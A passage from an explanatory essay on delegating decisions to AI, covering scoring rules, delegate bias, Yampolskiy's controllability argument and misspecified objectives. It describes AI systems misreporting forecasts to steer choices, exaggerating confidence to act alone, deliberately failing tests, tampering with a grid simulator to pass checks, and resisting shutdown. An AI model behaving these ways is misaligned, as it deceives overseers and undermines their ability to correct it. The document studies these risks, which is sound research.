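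An AI may not need such encouragement, which would weaken the case for giving it formal authority. But it can gain real authority quickly. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift control to a subordinate, and someone who approves hundreds of an AI's decisions a day faces both. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, adds that a system which chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers still approve every decision. This is one way passive loss of control could happen.

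### Paying for honest forecasts

A principal who can pay the delegate, or reward it in training, might try to buy honest information. This works for a single event. Suppose the AI reports a probability r that a treatment will cure Ana's back pain, and receives 1 − (r − ω)², where ω is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the AI expects

1 − (r − p)² − p(1 − p),

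which is highest when r equals p. Statisticians call such a payment a strictly proper scoring rule, because honesty is the only best report.

The scheme breaks down when Ana uses the forecasts to choose between treatments. Suppose treatment A has a 60 per cent chance of working and treatment B has a 10 per cent chance. If the AI is honest, Ana picks A, and the AI's expected score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If it says that A has no chance of working but is honest about B, she picks B, and its expected score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The AI gains by steering her towards a treatment that will probably fail, because that treatment's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie about A because Ana never tries it.

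Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no other payment rule solves the problem if the principal always takes the option with the best forecast. The main reason is that the AI's payment can depend only on its report and on what happens with the option taken. For example, A might have a 60 per cent chance in two situations, while B has 10 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second. Ana picks A whichever situation the AI reports, and A's chance is the same in both, so each report earns the same expected payment in both situations. For honesty to be strictly best, the first report would have to earn more than the second in the first situation and less than the second in the second situation, which is impossible.

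Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, describe two repairs. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that honesty about every option becomes optimal again if the principal commits to choosing at random, with some chance for each option, and divides the payment by the chance of the option that comes up. If Ana tries option i with probability qᵢ and then pays Sᵢ/qᵢ, where Sᵢ is the usual score for that option, the AI expects

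Σ qᵢ × (Sᵢ/qᵢ) = Σ Sᵢ.

The probabilities cancel, so the AI can't gain by influencing them. But Ana must actually try the worse treatment sometimes. With a 5 per cent chance of B, her overall chance of a cure falls from 60 to 57.5 per cent. Reducing the chance of B to 0.1 per cent would make this loss negligible, but the AI's score after B would then be a thousand times the normal score. Random choice is also hard to accept when a bad option could do irreversible harm.

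The second repair is to ask for less information. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that when the forecasts determine the decision, the principal can elicit only the expected value of the recommended option. For example, Ana could ask for one recommendation and its probability of success, r, then pay the AI 2r − r² if the treatment works and charge it r² if it doesn't. If the AI believes the treatment will work with probability p, it expects to earn 2pr − r². This is highest when it reports r = p, which gives it an expected p². The AI now prefers recommending A, for an expected 0.36, to recommending B, for 0.01. Ana gets the right treatment and an honest estimate of its chances, but learns nothing reliable about the alternative.

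Lovén and colleagues study a related conflict in AI agents that need approval to act. An agent reports how confident it is, and the principal approves the action if the reported confidence is above a threshold. If the agent's reward also increases when it acts alone, it has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the threshold is 90 per cent, acting alone adds 0.04 to the agent's reward, and overstating its confidence by d lowers its accuracy score by d². The agent will exaggerate by up to 20 percentage points, so when it reports 90 per cent, its actual confidence could be anywhere from 70 to 90. Even if the principal raised the threshold to 100 per cent, every action with more than an 80 per cent chance of success would still be approved.

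One impossibility theorem shows that if some tasks are beyond what an AI agent can do reliably, it can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without asking. Any two of the three are possible. The two proposed solutions, commitment and a separation of roles, both give up full autonomy. The number of observations needed to detect exaggerated confidence grows as 1/Δ² as the exaggeration Δ shrinks, so halving the exaggeration quadruples the number needed.

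### Guarantees for delegated search and delegated votes

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg studied a delegate that searches for options and proposes one, such as an AI looking for a flat. They proved that the principal can expect at least half of what she would get by searching the same options herself, however much the delegate's tastes differ from hers.

She accepts any proposal worth at least τ to her, and she sets τ so that the best option found has an even chance of reaching it. Let Xᵢ be the value to her of option i, and let (Xᵢ − τ)⁺ be the amount by which it exceeds τ, or zero if it doesn't.

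- Half the time, at least one option reaches τ, and the delegate proposes one that does. This is worth at least τ/2 to her on average.
- For any option that exceeds τ, there is at least an even chance that no other option does. The delegate must then propose it, so she also gets at least half of Σ E(Xᵢ − τ)⁺.
- The best option is never worth more than τ + Σ (Xᵢ − τ)⁺, so the two parts add up to at least half of its expected value.

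The proof assumes that the options' values are independent draws from distributions she knows, that she can check the value of the delegate's proposal, and that the delegate prefers any acceptable option to none. The second assumption is the most doubtful when the AI understands the options better than she does. When all three hold, she will often do much better than half. For example, with three options whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best is worth 0.75 on average. If the delegate's tastes are unrelated to hers, accepting anything above 0.5 gives her an average of about 0.66.

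People can also delegate to each other in a liquid democracy, where each voter either votes or passes their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia examined this in 2018 for questions with one correct answer. Suppose a town has 25 experts who are right 80 per cent of the time and 100 other residents who guess, and that they make their mistakes independently. If everyone votes, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. If everyone delegates to the same expert, the town is right only 80 per cent of the time. If the votes are split evenly among the experts, so that each casts five, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

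Under a local rule, people decide whether to delegate by looking only at their own acquaintances. Kahng and colleagues proved that no such rule can both avoid noticeable harm in every large group and bring a noticeable benefit in some. A rule that centrally limits how many votes one person may carry can do both under certain conditions. Procaccia and others later found that such a limit may be unnecessary. If people delegate at random in ways that tend to favour better-informed voters, votes seldom pile up on a few people, and both guarantees very probably hold for large groups.

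These results depend on the experts making different mistakes. If thousands of people hand their votes to assistants that run the same language model, the assistants will tend to make the same mistakes, so the town will in effect be relying on one expert.

### When the delegate's bias is unknown

Ana knew that her AI had a bias of exactly six extra minutes. Nobody knows a real AI's bias that precisely, but its developers can change it, whereas an employer can rarely change a manager's.

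Reward can even remove Ana's loss. If training deducts t points for each hour of exercise, the AI minimises (a − θ − b)² + ta and chooses θ + b − t/2. With b = 0.1 and t = 0.2, it chooses exactly θ. But if its real bias is b′, Ana's loss is (b′ − 0.1)², which depends on how far the developers misjudged the bias rather than on the size of the bias itself. The method also works only if the AI keeps responding to the deduction after training.

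*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* distinguishes the average bias a training method is likely to produce from the uncertainty about that bias, and uses "interpretability" to mean a reduction in the uncertainty. With full discretion, the expected loss is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. An AI whose bias averages zero with a standard deviation of six minutes therefore produces the same expected loss as one that always adds six minutes. When the principal adjusts the limits to suit the AI, lower bias and lower uncertainty are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the principal also has the other.

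Whether testing can reveal the bias depends on how bias relates to ability. A capable AI can fail tests on purpose, but a weak one can't pass tests beyond its ability. If more capable systems are less biased, the principal can give more freedom to those that do well, so capable systems have no reason to hide their ability. In the paper's model, she then does as well as if she knew each system's ability and bias. If more capable systems are more biased, she would want to give them less freedom, so they would pretend to be weak. Testing then doesn't help her, and the best she can do is set the same limits for every system.

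The paper also describes a weaker AI that supervises a stronger one by choosing how to reward it. With a well-designed menu of reward schemes, the principal gets her ideal result even if the supervisor has an unknown bias of its own. This requires the supervisor to see the stronger system's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning.

A paper by He and colleagues drops the assumption that the principal knows how likely each value of θ is, and judges every rule by its worst case. In Ana's example, no fixed set of permitted decisions can then beat full discretion, which has a worst-case loss of 0.01, but random limits can. The best rule always allows one low default, forbids everything just above it, and sometimes permits a range of higher choices with random bounds. If the bias is 0.5, this rule reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17, but if the bias is 0.1, it makes almost no difference.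 The rule is still optimal when the principal knows only the direction of the bias and an upper limit on its size.

Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) assume that the principal doesn't know the delegate's preferences either. They find that for decisions on a single scale, permitting a range without gaps is always among the principal's best options. Uncertainty about the delegate can even justify more discretion, including permitting decisions that would never be best for the principal.

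An AI might also be an outright adversary. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that chooses which patients to treat and may be either aligned or hostile. A treated patient counts as +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and an untreated patient counts as 0. The hospital can fix the share of patients the AI treats and restrict the data it sees. Suppose the treatment would help 30 per cent of a group, so that without the AI the hospital would treat nobody:

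| Data the AI sees | Share it treats | Average result if aligned | Average result if hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 30% | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Never puts a patient's chance of benefit below 20% | 12.5% | +0.125 | −0.075 |

With unrestricted data, the possible harm is as large as the possible gain. With the restricted data, the AI can still identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not those certain to suffer, so a hostile AI can do less harm. Fudenberg and Liang prove that one-sided restrictions like this are best for groups that treatment is unlikely to help, and that the opposite restriction is best for groups it is likely to help. A cautious hospital should use the AI only for groups where the odds of success are close to even. To apply these results, the hospital has to know how much the AI could learn from the data, which is hard to judge if the AI finds patterns that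 people miss.

The organisation that uses an AI is often not the one that trained it. Park gave 20 business dilemmas to small language models released in 2024 and 2025, then added pressure such as a looming bankruptcy. Before alignment training, one open model abandoned the safer or more honest option in 67 per cent of the cases where it had first favoured it, compared with 9 per cent after training. The same model ranked shareholders first 69 per cent of the time before training and 28 per cent after. Park considers this a governance problem because a company that rents a model can't undo the developer's training choices. But a hospital or a bank might prefer a delegate that doesn't give up safety under pressure, so the rigidity is a fault only when the developer's priorities are wrong.

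How well aligned an AI has to be depends on how much the principal delegates to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that a principal willing to delegate every possible decision must regard the AI as almost perfectly aligned, meaning that she would agree with all its preferences between actions if she learned its beliefs and aims. Delegating one kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement if the AI is better informed or has access to better options.

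One of their examples shows how bias can outweigh better knowledge. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it closed. Always opening it earns her 2 points on average. Bob knows one of the two values that aren't in the box. If he shared her aims, his decisions would earn her 2.33 points on average. But he overvalues opening the box by 4 points half the time and undervalues it by 3 points the other half, so his decisions earn her only 1.92. She therefore does better to decide for herself, though a slightly smaller bias or slightly better information could reverse that.

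Delegated control is close to the case that demands near-perfect alignment, because the AI also chooses which decisions to take. When the authority is narrower, the amount of discretion can depend on the task. Tomašev and colleagues suggest considering how serious a failure would be, how easy the result is to check, and whether it can be undone. By those standards, an AI needs less trust to draft Ana's emails than to send them.

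## Do these theorems show that AI cannot be controlled?

Limits on a delegate's discretion work only if people can enforce them. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control the most capable AI systems, citing several theorems from the previous sections as evidence.

### Yampolskiy's argument

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. His argument that it can't has four premises:

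1. To control such an AI, people would have to solve certain sub-problems, such as learning what people want, combining their values and verifying software.
2. Researchers have proved that these sub-problems are unsolvable.
3. If solving one problem requires solving another that is unsolvable, the first is unsolvable too.
4. Where human survival is at stake, partial safety is not enough.

The first three premises imply that full control is impossible, and the fourth implies that anything less is inadequate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a later version of the argument that Yampolskiy gave in a podcast. In that version, keeping a superintelligence under control forever is like building a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever without any bugs and keep it bug-free for a hundred years or more, with no second chance if they failed.

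Yampolskiy also has his own short proof. Suppose an AI under explicit control, which follows orders to the letter, receives the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has violated the order, so either way there is an order it doesn't follow.

Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge in their survey that this proof covers only explicit control, and only under what they call degenerate conditions. It also applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a person, and to a person's control over themselves. A soldier can't obey the order "Disobey!", for example, but that doesn't mean generals have no control over their armies. The survey leaves open whether implicit, aligned and delegated control are possible.

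### The case against idealized values

Yampolskiy has a separate argument against delegated control, aimed at Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition. Under this proposal, an AI would carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer to the people we want to be. It would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

Yampolskiy calls today's humanity H₀ and the idealized humanity at the end of this process H₁₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. An AI that served H₁₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ would be under their control, not ours. Today's people would not accept the values of H₁₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, so the AI would have to force those values on them, or alter or replace them. H₁₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ might decide that having children is wrong, which would lead to extinction.

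He also argues that an ideal adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful, and that if its values differ from ours, we are neither in control nor safe. The first claim is mistaken, because an adviser can share our values and still know more than we do. If Ana wants to be home by seven and doesn't know that the road is closed, a delegate that takes another road serves the values she already has.

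The argument is more convincing when the values change. Ana might agree to a long process of reflection and still reject its result. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this by requiring the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way those people want, which gives people today a say in the method. But they couldn't check the result, and two reasonable methods might lead to different values.

Yampolskiy compares people under a benevolent superintelligence to babies, who are better off with parents but are not in charge. Whether this would be a loss of control depends on the definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) asks whether control is influence over other things or the ability to achieve what one wants, and points out that a farmer who can't cook will go hungry after a great harvest. Brcic and Yampolskiy combine the two ideas by saying that A controls B if A can influence B to bring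 about the states A wants. By this definition, babies have very little control, but people could control a delegate that acts without orders, provided they could still correct it when it got something wrong.

### Does control require perfect solutions?

The three passengers can still stop the car even though Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect rule for ranking their destinations. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a passenger may sometimes gain by lying to the delegate. This may be unfair to the others, but the delegate is still bound by its instructions. Yampolskiy claims that solving the control problem would mean that established results are wrong, but that follows only if control requires the exact conditions that the theorems rule out.

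In many cases an approximate solution may be enough. For example, a lottery can guarantee an average distance at most about 2.12 times the best, and a cap on the AI's choices leaves Ana with only a small loss. Yampolskiy has argued that nobody can predict a superintelligence precisely and consistently, but Brcic and Yampolskiy note that imperfect predictions could still be good enough. They also conclude that probabilistic guarantees of safety remain attainable.

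How good such a guarantee has to be depends on how the risk changes over time. If an AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 37 per cent. If the annual risk is 0.01 per cent, the chance is 99 per cent. And if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 per cent, however long people use the AI. An imperfect guarantee can therefore provide lasting safety, but only if the risk is very small or keeps falling. The theorems don't rule this out for a superintelligence, though nobody has shown that developers can achieve it.

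### Arbitrary systems, designed systems and worst cases

Some of Yampolskiy's evidence comes from computer science. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to alignment, but also points out that developers can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations that they have already proved to be aligned. For instance, if the last component of a car's software caps the requested speed at 100 kilometres an hour, nobody has to analyse the rest of the software to know that the final request will never exceed that limit. Someone still has to define what counts as aligned, however, which brings back the problems of learning and combining preferences.

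Yampolskiy accepts that developers could in theory design a safe system instead of testing an arbitrary one, but he doubts that they will. He notes that a leading machine learning conference attracts over 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, the chance that one of them builds the first general AI is about 9 per cent. He therefore estimates a 91 per cent chance that people will have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

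This is a guess about the AI industry, and attendance at a workshop is weak evidence for it. Developers routinely train models on human feedback, so their models are not arbitrary programs. But they don't build large neural networks from proven operations, so current systems lack the guarantee that Melo and colleagues describe.

Designers can also avoid some of the conditions of the theorems on collective choice, for example by limiting a delegate to decisions on which preferences are single-peaked. This is harder when the delegate has broad authority, because it can't choose which disagreements it will face.

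Yampolskiy studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would also work for easier ones. But even if the worst case has no solution, the easier ones might still have one. He leaves the easier cases to future work and accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

Typical cases can be much milder than the worst. For example, majority cycles are rare in national elections. But a problem's rarity in typical cases may be a poor guide to an AI that searches through a vast number of options, because its choices are not a random sample. A more thorough search is more likely to find an option that scores well only because of a flaw in the objective.

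### Governments and courts

Many of the same theorems apply to governments and courts. Legislatures must combine conflicting preferences, panels of judges must combine judgements, and both make decisions that affect future people. They often do this badly, but they still function, partly because voters can replace a government and a higher court can overturn a ruling. No theorem in the previous sections rules out similar checks on a delegate.

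The usual reply is that an AI may act faster, more widely and less reversibly. A judge's mistake affects one case at a time, whereas a single model could repeat its mistake in a million cases before anyone appeals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that many people who fear extinction believe activating a superintelligence before solving alignment would be irreversible, because people could never regain control or change its goals. But according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below the level of superintelligence, and a partial loss may leave them time to recover.

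This reply is serious, but it depends on the speed, reach and power of AI rather than on the theorems. Arrow's theorem applies equally to a village council and a superintelligence, so it can't explain why one would be more dangerous than the other.

### When small errors grow

A small error in a delegate's objective sometimes has only small effects. The AI that always aimed to have Ana exercise six minutes too long did her little harm, because its target was never far from her ideal. But if an objective leaves out something people care about, the harm can grow as the AI pursues that objective further.

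Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a website that recommends content. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Overall welfare is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the AI's objective, because these are easier to measure. With numbers filled in, the result might look like this:

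| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | AI's objective | Overall welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The AI makes things better at first, because revenue and engagement were low. After the second row, it makes things worse, although its own score keeps rising.

The damage in this table stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted attributes can fall far enough, welfare eventually drops below any level, however low. Among all possible states of the world at or above such a level, one scores highest on the AI's objective. But the AI can score higher still by reducing an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources for one that the objective includes. The state that scores highest overall must therefore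 lie below that level.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- More of each attribute is always better, but the attributes compete for limited resources.
- A large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or unacceptable.
- At least one omitted attribute can become bad enough to outweigh the gains.
- The AI optimises its objective as far as possible, and the objective never changes.

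Under these conditions, an objective that includes 99 of the 100 things people care about can still lead to disaster. The last assumption is the easiest for developers to avoid.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. It considers a highly capable AI with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In one example, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes create a risk of a catastrophic blackout. An AI that acted at random would probably do little harm, because it would lack the skill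 to get its changes accepted.

Developers can correct any single flaw of this kind once they know about it, but there may be too many possible flaws to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that the number of bits of information required is at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here v is the lowest acceptable average result, on a scale where the best possible result is 1. An AI with an objective unrelated to people's preferences would achieve an average result close to zero, and q is that average plus half a standard deviation. The last quantity, p, is a capable AI's highest chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is small, the objective has to cover many alternatives, because the AI may be unable to achieve the first few safe outcomes.

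If v is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the objective needs about 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least that many comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement could be far greater.

Their main result assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic, since anyone who knows that a blackout on Monday would be bad can infer that one on Tuesday would be bad too. They also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. An AI could also learn from existing records. Yampolskiy quotes Stuart Russell's observation that a vast amount of text and film shows people acting and others reacting.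 However, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what an AI can infer from such records without further assumptions.

### Safeguards for imperfect objectives

One safeguard is to optimise less. In the website example, stopping at the second row would give people the highest possible welfare. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even an AI whose objective contains very little information can produce better results than no AI if developers limit its capabilities by the right amount. They call this Goldilocks' law. Developers already apply such limits when they penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting point or stop its training early.

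It is hard to know when to stop, because the AI's own score keeps rising after welfare has begun to fall. The theorem guarantees that a suitable limit exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. A strict limit also loses some of the benefits of a capable AI, and Yampolskiy expects less restricted systems to outcompete more restricted ones. He suggests investigating a collection of powerful but narrow systems instead of a single general one.

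Another safeguard is continued human input. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a case where a person can change the AI's objective or switch it off at regular intervals. At each step, the person should list in the objective the attributes that would currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. In the website example, the person should list revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then switch the AI off.

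This method guarantees improvement if three conditions hold. First, the AI must not waste resources. If it did, it could destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Second, it must change the world slowly compared with how quickly people react. Third, it must not interfere with their ability to correct it. The second condition directly addresses the worry about speed, but it would prevent a delegate from making large changes overnight.

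Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an AI that leaves unchanged every attribute omitted from its objective. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, and if people also keep updating the objective, the process eventually reaches the best possible state. But protecting attributes that nobody has listed would be hard for an AI. When several people share a delegate, they have to agree on each update, so they still need an aggregation rule.

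Brcic and Yampolskiy consider human input a necessary part of any safe system, partly because people's preferences change. They suggest that the AI could offer options, none of which is worse than another on every criterion, and let a person choose one and later undo the choice. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy likewise wants an "undo" button in case putting AI in charge turns out badly. He contrasts this with Yudkowsky's expectation that people will at some point make a final decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion.

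Reversibility helps with mistakes that people notice in time. Some harms, such as a death or the publication of a secret, can't be reversed, and an AI might resist attempts to switch it off. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that researchers have found both possibility and impossibility results on this, depending on what they assume about the AI.

The last of these proposals, Yampolskiy's "personal universes", deals with disagreement by giving each person a simulated world that follows their own preferences, so that nobody has to combine different people's preferences. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that simulated events are easy to undo, but describe the idea as a conceptual solution that may not be practical. It wouldn't satisfy the Prude, who cares what others read, and someone would still have to decide how to share the computing power.

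### Using the theorems to design better systems

Other researchers treat the theorems as a guide to design. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* proposes this for cases in which people give a developer conflicting feedback. In practice, according to Halpern and colleagues, researchers first identify the voting rule hidden in a training method, then use the theorems' conditions to find where it fails, and then look for a better rule among those voting scholars have already studied. For example, the discovery that reward fitting resembles a Borda count led researchers to test reward fitting with near-duplicate answers.

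Bachmann and colleagues extend this approach from training to the whole of AI development, which they call "collective control". They argue that the people a system affects should have a say in what data it learns from, who labels the data and how, which type of model developers use, what it optimises and how it behaves in use. Most people are not experts in machine learning, so advocacy groups or regulators could represent them on technical questions. Different groups might deserve different weight at different stages, and Bachmann and colleagues want people to decide those weights democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts.

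Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework for comparing methods, which they have not tested on real institutions. It concerns how a society can influence the organisations that build AI, whereas Yampolskiy asks whether humanity could restrain a superintelligence. A fair vote could still produce an incomplete objective, which a powerful AI might pursue with disastrous results. But Yampolskiy's argument doesn't show that such votes are pointless, since they could also decide how fast an AI may act and who can switch it off.

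The first decision on Bachmann and colleagues' list is whether to build an AI for a particular purpose at all. Yampolskiy likewise wants people to consider moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI. He presents his results as a reason to do more safety research, not to give up.
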